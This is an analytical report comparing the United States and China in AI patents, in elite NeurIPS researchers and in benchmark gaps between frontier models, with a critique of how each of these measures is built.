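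This check is weak evidence of accuracy, however, because a poor classifier could also pass it. Suppose real Chinese AI patents have a citation preference of 5 for American AI patents, and other Chinese patents have a preference of 1. If half the patents labelled as AI were mistakes, the group would still average about 3, well above the rest. The check may also miss problems with Chinese AI patents that build mainly on domestic work, because it covers only links to American patents.

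Fang and colleagues also point out that the classifier gives most Chinese patents scores close to 0 or 1, but such scores can still be wrong. The two versions of the USPTO dataset classified 264,618 documents differently for machine learning, and in 42 percent of those cases one version rated the document as almost certainly AI while the other rated it as almost certainly not.

There is no hand-labelled sample of Chinese patents, so nobody can calculate the classifier's precision or recall in China, and the ratio between the two countries' counts depends on both. If recall were equal but precision were 90 percent for American patents and 70 percent for Chinese ones, the count would overstate China's total relative to the American one by 29 percent. Translation, or differences in how applicants in the two countries describe routine software, could cause such a gap. The error could also run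 the other way and understate China's output. If the same people labelled a few hundred randomly chosen Chinese patents and a matching American sample, the range of possible error would narrow considerably.

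## Does China lead in AI patents?

China's patent office now grants several times as many AI patents a year as the American one. That does not settle who leads, because a single dataset can support three different answers. Fang and colleagues ran their classifier on patents from both offices, but nobody has measured its accuracy on Chinese patents.

| Measure | China's office | US office | Result |
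|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted in 2023 | 183,302 | 48,197 | China ahead, 3.8 to 1 |
| AI as a share of all patents granted in 2023 | 20.5% | 21.2% | About level |
| AI patents granted, 2010–2023 | 651,629 | 659,504 | US ahead by 1% |

The 14-year totals are so close because China's patent office granted few AI patents in the early years and overtook the American office only in 2020. In 2014, AI made up 3 percent of the patents China granted and 15 percent of those the United States granted.

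The two shares have since converged, so China's lead in AI patents is no larger than its lead in patents overall. In this dataset, China's patent office granted 3.9 times as many patents overall in 2023. SCCEI, a Stanford University centre on China's economy, summarised the study in *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, which bases its headline on the yearly count.

### An incomplete American total

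The ratio of 3.8 is probably too high, because the dataset seems to lack more than a quarter of the patents the United States granted in 2023. Fang and colleagues give a total of 227,499, but the official figure is 315,245, according to the *IP5 Statistics Report 2023 Edition* (2024), published jointly by the world's five largest patent offices. WIPO's *Patents Highlights* gives the same official figure for patents on inventions, the kind Fang and colleagues set out to count, so the gap is unlikely to come from counting different types of patent. For China, the dataset's total of 895,488 is much closer to the official 920,797.

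If AI is as common among the missing patents as among the rest, the United States granted about 66,800 AI patents in 2023 and China about 188,500, a ratio of 2.8. The missing patents may also have exaggerated the decline in American patenting that Fang and colleagues report since 2020. Official grants fell by only 2.5 percent from 2022 to 2023. The missing patents distort the AI shares less, since they lower both the AI count and the total.

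### Offices and nationalities

A patent is valid only in the territory of the office that grants it, so companies apply wherever they want protection. Five of the ten largest holders of American AI patents in Fang and colleagues' data are Japanese or South Korean: Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba. The ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents are all Chinese.

Official statistics for all technologies show the same contrast. In 2023, American residents received 47 percent of the patents the US office granted, and Chinese residents received 7.6 percent. Chinese residents received 89 percent of the patents the Chinese office granted. The Chinese office granted 2.9 times as many patents as the American one in total, but 5.5 times as many when only grants to each country's own residents are counted.

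Even the number of American patents depends on whether the inventor's or the applicant's address counts. *Global competitors outpace U.S. in patents*, from the US National Science Foundation, credits 152,000 of the US patents granted in 2022 to domestic inventors. The IP5 Offices, which go by the applicant's residence, credit 141,938 to the United States for the same year.

Fang and colleagues do not split their yearly AI counts by the applicant's country, so a recount must use shares from other sources. Hötte and colleagues found that American applicants held 62 to 75 percent of US AI patents, depending on the method, well above their share of all patents. If we apply those shares to the corrected American total and the 89 percent share to the Chinese total, China leads by between 3.3 and 4.0 to 1. This is a rough estimate, because the American shares cover 1990 to 2019 and the Chinese share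 is for all technologies. It also leaves out patents that each country's applicants hold abroad.

### Applications, grants and families

A patent count can include applications or grants, and the number of grants depends partly on how an office examines applications. In 2023, the US office rejected 47 percent of the applications it processed, and the Chinese office rejected 33 percent. Chinese examiners may be more lenient, or American applicants may make broader claims, but we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

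Counting patent families counts each invention once, even if the applicant also files abroad or submits follow-up applications, as American applicants often do. The table below uses figures from WIPO and the IP5 Offices for all technologies, because no comparable set exists for AI.

| Measure | China | United States | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications received by the office, 2023 | 1,677,701 | 598,090 | 2.8 |
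| Applications filed anywhere by the country's residents, 2023 | 1.64 million | 518,364 | 3.2 |
| Patents granted by the office, 2023 | 920,797 | 315,245 | 2.9 |
| Patents granted by the office to the country's own residents, 2023 | 819,234 | 148,071 | 5.5 |
| Share of the world's patent families, 2021 | 67.8% | 7.3% | 9.3 |
| Applications filed abroad, 2023 | 120,215 | 242,467 | 0.5 |
| Share of families with a filing abroad, 2019–2020 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 0.6 |

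China's lead is largest in patent families, at more than 9 to 1, but the United States leads in families with a filing abroad. Applicants in China filed 96.7 percent of their families at a single office. Foreign filing is expensive, so WIPO treats it as a sign that the applicant expects the invention to be valuable.

Counting utility models, a weaker form of protection with a shorter term and easier requirements, could make China's lead even larger. Applicants in China filed more than 3 million of these in 2023, about 98 percent of the world total. Fang and colleagues leave them out.

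Counts of AI patents differ in the same ways, and also in how they define AI. Stanford HAI uses the European Patent Office's PATSTAT database and credits China with 97,990 of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States with 15,920, a ratio of 6.2. Its worldwide total for 2023 works out to about 121,000, while Fang and colleagues found more than 231,000 at just two offices, so its definition of AI is evidently much narrower than theirs. Adjusting for population shrinks China's lead over the United States to 1.5 to 1 and puts South Korea first, with 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people.

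Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patents submitted* (2026) uses CSET's figures, which count applications. The figures count each invention once and credit the country where the applicant first filed, regardless of the inventor's nationality, so a Canadian company that files first in the United States adds to the American total. *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data*, an OECD technical paper, proposes another definition of AI patents, which combines patent classes with AI keywords that analysts can update.

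### Generative AI

These totals are all poor measures of patenting in the technology behind chatbots. In both countries, planning and control is the largest of Fang and colleagues' seven categories and language processing is the smallest. WIPO has therefore counted patents on generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. It counts patent families at publication, usually about 18 months after filing, and credits them to the places where the inventors are based.

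In its first count, WIPO found more than 38,000 generative AI patent families from China between 2014 and 2023, six times the American number, according to Global Issues' *China-based inventors lead on global GenAI patents* (2024). WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) added more than 43,000 Chinese families from 2024 and 2025, about three-quarters of the world total for those years.

The yearly US count has nonetheless been growing faster. It rose from 1,185 patent families in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025, a factor of 3.7, while China's grew by a factor of about 2.7. The ratio of China's count to the US count therefore fell by roughly a quarter, even though the gap in number of families widened.

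A single company can also greatly change a country's figures. Japan's output rose from 398 patent families in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, moving the country past South Korea into third place. Most of the increase came from SoftBank, a telecommunications and investment group, which published almost 3,000 families, nearly all in 2025. That made SoftBank the world's largest holder of generative AI patents, ahead of Tencent and with almost three times as many as Google's parent company, Alphabet.

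Only about 9 percent of the generative AI patent families published in 2025 had been published in two or more jurisdictions. WIPO attributes this partly to China, whose applicants file mostly at home, and partly to how recent the patents are, since many applicants seek foreign protection later. The worldwide figure for all technologies suggests that counting only these international families would greatly reduce China's lead and might reverse it.

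### Subsidies and low-value patents

Critics of Chinese patent statistics argue that government subsidies and administrative targets have rewarded the number of patents more than their value. Fang and colleagues cite two studies behind this concern: Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi (2015) on how subsidy programmes affected patent quality, and Lily Fang, Josh Lerner and colleagues (2018) on corruption, subsidies and innovation.

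The filing pattern fits the criticism, because an applicant who wants a subsidy or needs to meet a target has little reason to pay for protection abroad. WIPO offers another explanation, that applicants in a very large economy may not need foreign markets. But American applicants, whose economy is even larger, filed 47 percent of their applications abroad in 2023, compared with 7 percent for Chinese applicants.

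Citations may be weaker evidence for the critics than a comparison with the United States alone suggests. In Stanford HAI's data, 44 percent of Chinese AI patents were still uncited about ten years after publication, compared with 42 percent of South Korean, 35 percent of European and 19 percent of American ones, so the American patents are the unusual ones. This may be partly because applicants at the US office must disclose relevant earlier work they know about, which produces more citations, many of them to other American patents.

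### What investors think the patents are worth

Fang and colleagues tested the criticism with share prices. If companies collected patents only to obtain subsidies, they reasoned, investors would pay little attention to a new one. They used a method that Leonid Kogan and colleagues published in 2017, which measures how far a company's share price moves, relative to the market, around the day it receives a patent. In simplified form:

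value per patent = (company's return − market's return) × company's market value ÷ number of patents it received that day

Suppose a company worth $20 billion gains 0.3 percent around the grant date while the market gains 0.1 percent. The extra 0.2 percent is worth $40 million. If the company received four patents that day, each is valued at $10 million. The full method also adjusts for random price movements and for the fact that investors partly expected the grant.

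In both countries, AI patents in all seven technologies were worth more on average than other patents. The premium was largest for machine learning, planning and language processing in the United States, and for language processing, knowledge processing and vision in China. Fang and colleagues conclude that subsidies alone are unlikely to explain Chinese AI patenting, at least among listed companies.

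The share-price test covers only listed firms, so it excludes much of Chinese AI patenting. Five of the ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents are universities, and Huawei is also unlisted. SCCEI says the premium extends to patents held by universities, and Fang and colleagues conclude that it extends to "non-market actors", but the share-price test cannot support either claim about universities.

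The premium is also measured relative to other patents from the same country. If subsidies had filled China's patent system with nearly worthless patents, AI patents could be worth more than average and still be worth little. Their absolute value would be more informative. Fang and colleagues found that it is lower in China, which they attribute to smaller companies and a smaller stock market.

Company size alone could produce some of the premium. The formula multiplies a percentage movement by the company's market value, so the same movement gives a patent from a giant like Tencent a far higher estimated value than one from a small manufacturer. It also gives the same value to every patent a company receives on the same day, whether or not the patent is about AI. Comparing a company's AI patents with other patents it received on different days would be a better test.

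For patents whose owners have no share price, Fang and colleagues used citations by private companies. They calculated how often private Chinese companies cite AI patents from each kind of owner, relative to that group's share of all patents, and scaled the results to add up to 1.

| Owner of the cited patent | Score | Score with no preference |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | 0.467 | 0.333 |
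| State-owned companies | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Universities and research institutes | 0.212 | 0.333 |

They add the last two scores, get 0.533, and conclude that private companies are more likely to build on the state sector's inventions than on those of other private companies. But with three kinds of owner, any two would together score 0.667 if companies had no preference, so the result supports the opposite conclusion. Relative to the number of patents available, private companies cite one another about 1.5 times as often as they cite state-owned companies, and 2.2 times as often as they cite universities and institutes. State-owned companies' patents get close to their expected share of citations, which is evidence that they are not worthless. The evidence for university patents is weaker.

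### Who cites whom

The United States leads clearly in patent citations. By Stanford HAI's count, 52 percent of citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024 went to American patents and 30 percent to Chinese ones. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, also ranks China first in number of patents and the United States first in citation impact. But a total for these years favours the United States because its patents are older on average and have had more time to collect citations. Patents from every country also tend to cite domestic ones.

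Fang and colleagues tried to measure how much each country relies on the other's technology. Their index adjusts for the number of patents available to cite:

relative citation propensity = (citations to foreign patents ÷ foreign patents available) ÷ (citations to domestic patents ÷ domestic patents available)

A value of 1 means that inventors cite foreign and domestic patents equally often, after adjusting for how many of each are available. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less heavily than other American patents do. The imbalance is strongest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and weaker in hardware. Citations between the two countries have risen in both directions since 2005, and Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the American and Chinese AI industries have not separated.

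Stanford HAI reports the opposite imbalance, with American filings citing Chinese AI patents often and Chinese filings citing American ones much less. Both can be right, because Stanford HAI compares shares of all citations without adjusting for how much each country cites overall. In an invented example, each country has the same number of patents available to cite:

| | Citations to the other country | Citations to its own country | Relative propensity |
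|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI patents | 200 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| American AI patents | 300 | 5,000 | 0.06 |

The American patents make more foreign citations, but the Chinese patents rely more on foreign work relative to domestic work. The relative figure is a better guide to dependence because a long list of citations can reflect American disclosure rules as much as learning.

The adjusted figure also has a flaw, because it treats patents from the US office as American knowledge. A Chinese patent that cites a US patent held by Samsung or Huawei would count as relying on the United States. More than half of US patents go to foreign applicants, so the index measures reliance on technology patented in the United States, some of which comes from China.

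### Secrets, software and open release

Patent counts leave out inventions that companies keep secret. An applicant must publish how an invention works, so a company has little reason to patent methods that run on its own servers, where rivals cannot inspect them. OpenAI had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, compared with SoftBank's 2,985 patent families. WIPO notes that OpenAI's patents cover product features such as code generation and image generation, not the basic design of its models, and infers that the company relies mainly on secrecy and speed. A ranking by patents would place OpenAI, one of the field's most influential companies, far below State Grid, China's electricity network operator, which has 1,144 generative AI patent families.

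Other developers publish their work without patenting it. Releasing a method openly can prevent anyone else from patenting it later and may attract outside programmers who improve it. WIPO credits open-weight models such as Meta's Llama with letting many more companies and researchers build on advanced AI, but a patent count omits this work unless someone also files an application.

Counting shared software produces a different ranking from counting patents. Stanford HAI counted AI projects that at least ten users had marked with a star on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. In 2025, 31.7 percent of these projects came from the United States and 11 percent from China. American projects had collected 30 million stars over the years, compared with 9 million for Chinese ones. These figures probably understate China's contribution, because they exclude domestic sites such as Gitee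 and GitCode, which many Chinese programmers use.

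## Where the top AI researchers work

Some analysts compare countries by the researchers who work in them, because papers, patents and software all come from people. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's Carnegie China centre published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. The Information reported in *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* that China's share of elite AI researchers rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent.

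### Who counts as elite

An elite researcher in this study is anyone who wrote or co-wrote a paper accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, the largest of the main machine learning conferences. That year it accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. The career histories came from OpenReview, the website where authors submit their papers and describe their own education and jobs. AI tools helped process the data, and people checked the results (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

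Ma and Yang could trace both the undergraduate and graduate education of 10,280 authors, about 40 percent of the total. Of these, 4,174 worked in China and 3,514 in the United States, according to the Korean newspaper Herald Economy (2026).

A researcher's origin is defined as the country of their first degree. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, use the same definition and call it a rough proxy. Someone who grew up in Shanghai and took a first degree in California counts as American by this definition. A researcher's workplace can be a university, and the earlier studies in this series counted graduate students where they were studying. China's count of elite researchers therefore rises if a Chinese university admits more doctoral students and they publish at NeurIPS.

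The definition is also broad. NeurIPS labels its best papers "spotlights" or "orals." Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 683 spotlights and 77 orals among 5,275 accepted papers, or about 14 percent of the total. Counting only a higher tier has changed the result before. In data from the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019), the think tank that began the series, found that Chinese-born researchers did about 25 percent of the work in a wide upper tier but only about 9 percent in the most elite one. Those figures are old and concern researchers' origin, so they cannot show who leads in the top tier today.

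### Are 2022 and 2025 comparable?

MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker covered the 2019 and 2022 conferences, and Carnegie took over the work after MacroPolo closed in 2025. For 2019, the tracker's staff chose 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and looked up their 675 authors on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public sources.

Ma and Yang kept the conference and the definition of origin, but they replaced the random sample with a much larger group of authors whose histories they could trace. If researchers in China fill in their profiles more often than researchers in the United States, this method exaggerates China's lead. China is ahead by 660 people in the sample, but that lead would disappear if the US share of the other 15,397 authors were only 4.3 percentage points higher than China's.

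A separate analysis makes this less likely. In *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

| Conference | Researchers counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 675 authors of random papers | 11% | 59% |
| 2022 | Random sample, as first reported | 28% | 42% |
| 2022 | Random sample, as reported in 2026 | 27.1% | 46.4% |
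| 2025 | Authors of 600 random papers | 37% | 32% |
| 2025 | 10,280 authors with known histories | 40.6% | 34.2% |

The two sets of shares for 2025 differ, but the ratio of China's share to the United States' is almost the same in both, at 1.16 and 1.19. Incomplete profiles therefore probably explain little of China's lead.

The starting point is less certain, because there are two versions of the 2022 figures. Sheehan and Zhuang give the older one. In the newer one, the American share is higher and the Chinese share is lower. A smaller total alone would have raised both shares, so the versions must differ in which researchers they include or where they place them. The tracker recorded both the country where each person worked and the country where the employer had its headquarters, and the two versions may have used different ones. Counting by headquarters would move staff at Microsoft's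 Beijing laboratory, for example, from China to the United States.

The United States led China by 14 points in 2022 according to the older figures, and by 19 according to the newer ones. China therefore gained either about 20 or about 26 points between 2022 and 2025, but it overtook the United States in both cases.

### A larger conference and larger teams

NeurIPS accepted about four times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, but was only slightly less selective. Its acceptance rate rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to 25 percent in 2025, when it accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) reports 7,896 papers for the main part of this year's conference, about 50 percent more than in 2025.

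When a conference grows this fast, a country can lose share even as its number of researchers rises. If each year's papers are divided according to where their authors work, the American portion grew from roughly 840 papers in 2019 to 1,990 in 2025, and the Chinese portion grew from about 160 to 2,360. The American share fell by 25 points over that period.

Some of China's growth may reflect a stronger motive among its researchers to publish at top conferences. The Economist notes that scientists at Chinese institutions often need such papers to win promotion. A rise in the number of authors can therefore come partly from researchers who were already in China but had previously published in other venues.

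Counting people removes the choice between full and fractional counting, because each author of a joint paper is counted where they work. However, it gives the tenth author of a paper as much weight as a sole author, and it counts someone with six papers only once. It also favors countries with large teams. If two countries produce ten papers each, one with teams of four and the other with teams of six, and nobody appears on more than one paper, the first country has 40 elite researchers and the second has 60.

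Team size does not explain China's lead. Teams have grown, from an average of 3.9 authors in the 2019 sample to between six and seven in the random sample for 2025, and the lead could have arisen if Chinese teams were larger than American ones. But The Economist also counted lead authors, one per paper, and found 2,152 in China and 1,810 in the United States, which is again a ratio of 1.19. Sampling error does not explain the lead either, because the count of lead authors covers nearly all of the year's papers.

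### Researchers who do not publish

All these counts rely on published papers, so they miss researchers whose employers keep their work secret. The Economist cautioned that leading American researchers increasingly work in "secretive frontier labs", whereas China's practice of releasing models openly may encourage its researchers to publish. The omission could be serious because companies build most notable AI models but write few of the papers.

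A fairly small number of unpublished researchers could change which country leads. If the shares in Ma and Yang's sample hold for all 25,677 authors, China leads by about 1,650 people, and the United States would draw level if it had that many more unpublished researchers of similar standing than China. The gap is between three and four times the number of people on a list The Economist examined of 483 contributors to GPT-5, an OpenAI model. That comparison favours the United States, because the list includes marketing, design and leadership staff, and some of the researchers on it may still publish. Chinese companies also have researchers who do not publish.

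In 2022, Google employed more of the elite researchers than any other institution, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. By 2025, Google had fallen to seventh, behind Peking University, Tsinghua University and four other universities, and Microsoft and Meta had dropped out of the top ten, Herald Economy reported. These changes fit the idea that American companies are withdrawing from the conference, but a company can also fall in the ranking without publishing less if universities increase their output faster.

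Google's rank also depends on how analysts treat people with two employers. In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) counted every distinct affiliation on each accepted paper at the same conference. Google came second in their count, after Tsinghua, according to KrASIA. The researchers noted that many leading authors now hold both a university post and a position at a large AI laboratory. If analysts assign each person only one workplace, some of Google's authors will count only for their universities.

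Following individual researchers over time gives better evidence than ranking institutions. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 41 of them in companies and 40 as professors. Many had moved from universities to companies since 2019. This method keeps track of people who stop publishing, whom a new sample of authors would miss. Tracing all the 2022 authors in the same way, and noting who had published since, would show how many experienced researchers in each country the 2025 count leaves out.

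### Training, migration and total numbers

Other measures of talent do not all put China first, even when they use the same sample.

| Measure, 2025 | China | United States | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite researchers with a first degree from the country | 57.4% | 13.3% | China |
| Elite researchers who work in the country | 40.6% | 34.2% | China |
| Share of the country's own graduates who work there | 68.7% | 88.7% | United States |
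| Gain or loss from migration | −1,729 | +2,145 | United States |
| Active AI researchers of all levels | 51,000 | 14,000 | China |

Counting unpublished researchers would not easily reverse China's lead in training, which already existed in the 2019 sample. In that sample, 29 percent of researchers had a first degree from China and 20 percent had one from the United States, but only 11 percent worked in China. People sometimes confuse where researchers trained with where they work. A July 2026 commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) criticised readers who had taken a chart of first degrees as evidence that China had overtaken the United States in AI. It pointed out that many of the graduates from China worked elsewhere.

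The migration figures compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so the net US gain of 2,145 researchers reflects moves made over whole careers, not just in 2025. Of the researchers in the sample who worked in the United States, about 1,250 had Chinese first degrees and about 1,210 had American ones. Because China trains so many researchers, more of them can leave, which makes a net loss more likely.

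The biggest change after 2022 was in where Chinese graduates settled. The share working in China rose from 56.6 percent in 2022 to 68.7 percent in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 31.8 to 21.2 percent. If the proportions had stayed at their 2022 levels, the United States would still have led in 2025, by about 40 percent to 34. Ma and Yang attribute the change to more jobs in China's AI industry and to tighter American visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering.

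China also has 3.6 times as many active AI researchers as the United States, according to figures from the data company Digital Science reported by the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Students make up 47 percent of the researchers in China and about 30 percent in the West, according to The Economist. If the Western figure holds for the United States, leaving out students reduces the ratio to about 2.8.

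Digital Science's American total looks low next to the conference data. Ma and Yang's shares imply that about 8,800 authors at NeurIPS in 2025 worked in the United States, which would be 63 percent of the active AI researchers Digital Science counts there. The figure for China is about 20 percent. American researchers may be that concentrated at the top of the field, but the definition of an active researcher may also exclude many people in the United States. It is still plausible that American researchers are more concentrated at the top than Chinese researchers, because China's lead in AI papers is also larger across the whole literature than among the most-cited work.

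Studies of return migration can give almost opposite impressions, depending on which researchers they sample. Johnston and Zegart, in *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, traced contributors to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China, and most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had returned. But people who work on a Chinese company's models are especially likely to live in China. Sheehan and Zhuang sampled people already established in the United States, who were especially likely to stay there. Neither group represents all Chinese researchers who go abroad.

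By The Economist's count, the share of NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China and a graduate degree from abroad who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. The share may rise further as recent graduates finish their first research jobs abroad. China AI Atlas, a dataset built from OpenReview profiles, includes 164 researchers who finished a doctorate in 2015 and 1,480 who finished in 2025. According to the Atlas, many of the recent graduates have not yet reached the point of deciding whether to return.

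The Economist projected that top researchers in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028 if the trend of the past decade continued. But if the American share kept falling at its average rate from 2019 to 2025, it would reach zero in about 2032, so the trend must slow at some point. When it slows will depend partly on where recent graduates settle.

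## How far apart are the best American and Chinese models?

Testing the models comes closer to measuring capability than counting papers, patents or researchers, but the size of the gap still depends on the test and the unit. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by around 3 percent, the smallest gap on record. Two months later, an article on Huxiu, the Chinese business site, reported an 18-point gap and no Chinese model in the world's top ten. Most of the difference between the two reports comes from the tests, and some comes from new American models.

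### Where the 3 percent comes from

The October figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* also called the June figure, 6 percent, a record low.

The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) gave the scores behind the 3 percent. They come from LiveBench, a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best model from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4:

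gap = (83.4 − 81.1) ÷ 83.4 = 2.8 percent

LiveBench scores have a maximum of 100, so DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6. Measured by points lost, the Chinese model did 14 percent worse. Failures may matter more than successes to someone who plans to let a model work unsupervised.

A gap measured as a percentage of the top score also tends to shrink as models improve. Suppose one model scores 70 out of 100 and its rival 60, and a year later they score 93 and 90. The gap falls from 14 to 3 percent, even though the weaker model goes from losing 33 percent more points than the stronger one to losing 43 percent more. This effect could explain some of the fall from 15 to 3 percent.

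The gap looks very different on harder tests. On October 27, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks. An updated V4.1 Flash scored 32, according to Yang Liang on the Chinese technology site DoNews (2026), while the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest among Chinese models. The table also includes the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time.

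| Test | Best American score | Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, early October | 83.4 | 81.1 (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 3% |
| Intelligence Index v5, late October | 58 | 32 (updated V4.1 Flash) | 45% |
| Intelligence Index v5, late October | 58 | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 21% |
| Intelligence Index v5, early December | 65 | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 28% |
| Progress Index, early December | 368 | 337 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 8% |

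The last two rows compare the same two models, tested by the same company, in the same week.

### Ratings without a true zero

Percentages make even less sense for Elo ratings, a system from chess that many AI leaderboards have adopted. On such a leaderboard, people see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and each model's rating rises or falls with its results. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

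chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A 45-point lead means that the better model wins about 56 percent of comparisons. The starting level is arbitrary, so the leaderboard's operator could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any predictions. But the same 45-point lead would then fall from 3 percent of a rating of 1,500 to 1.8 percent of a rating of 2,500.

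The same problem can make a gap look very large. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has published a chart of models on an Elo-type scale. Reading from that chart, tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* puts the best American model at about 1,250 in mid-2026 and the best Chinese one at about 800. That is a gap of 36 percent, but adding 1,000 points to every score would make it 20 percent. On an ordinary Elo scale, a 450-point lead means winning about 93 percent of comparisons, which is more informative than either percentage gap.

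### Gaps in months

A time lag avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero. It asks when the leading country first had a model as good as the other country's best model today:

lag = today's date − date when the leader first reached that score

The result doesn't change if someone adds 1,000 points to every score or doubles them all.

The research group Epoch AI, which also compiles the list of notable models, measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Using data to December 2025, it found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

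Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point of each other, so small revisions to the scores can change which models count as tied. In the 2025 data, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points behind OpenAI's o3. In Epoch's May 2026 data, the two models were 0.8 points apart, which counts as a tie. DeepSeek-V3.2's lag is shorter in the newer data because it is counted from a later American model.

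Companies release models every few weeks or months, so there is rarely an American model that scores exactly the same as a given Chinese one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three solutions: use the American model with the next-highest score, use the one with the next-lowest, or fit a smooth line to each country's progress. The first gives the shortest lag and the second the longest.

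The size of the lag depends on which American model it is counted from. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. Its lag is five months when counted from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher, and more than eight months when counted from GPT-5, which scored lower.

Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress gives another estimate of the lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024. When Kimi K2.6 came out, it was 6.1 points behind the best American model in Epoch's data, or about 5.3 months at that rate. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag rose to 6.6 months.

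These estimates are also quite uncertain statistically. Epoch's interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a span equal to about nine months of progress at the frontier. The lag itself is probably less uncertain, because the intervals for other models are lopsided in the same way, which suggests that part of the error affects all scores together.

The most recent estimate of the lag comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). He used the Progress Index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on December 3, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days before that date. He gave no margin of error. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared.

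Even the 64-day gap depends on which date counts as the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was already in Artificial Analysis's results on October 27, before its weights were public. Using that date gives a gap of 56 days.

### Open, closed and unreleased models

Many published estimates of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, and people often quote them as the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found the two gaps very similar, because nearly all leading Chinese models were open-weight and the best American ones were closed. It estimated the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025, and in May 2026 it estimated four months for 2026 so far.

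The average gap in the same May analysis is 8 points. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. Part of the difference probably comes from how Epoch counts the lag, since starting from the next model above makes it short.

If the comparison covers only open-weight models, China leads. On December 3, the best American open-weight model on Raschka's list, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, compared with 93 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which puts China almost three months ahead. A company that wants to run a model on its own computers might reasonably care most about this comparison, while a government worried about the most powerful systems would care more about closed models.

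All these figures exclude unreleased models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Counting those earlier results would lengthen the American lead only if American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do. Epoch, for example, dates the publication of o3 to December 20, 2024, and its release to April 16, 2025, so a lag measured from the earlier date would be almost four months longer.

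Estimates of the gap in months vary too. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and that the gap had since narrowed to two or three months. Raschka's figures are close to that narrower gap, but the US government's 2026 tests gave much longer lags.

### When a government tests its rival's models

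CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department, and has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. In its first report on DeepSeek, CAISI concluded that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

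CAISI's (2026) report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, drew more attention. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, level with GPT-5, and described the gap as widening. But less than three weeks earlier, Stanford HAI's annual report had found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Caixin's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) carried the same message.

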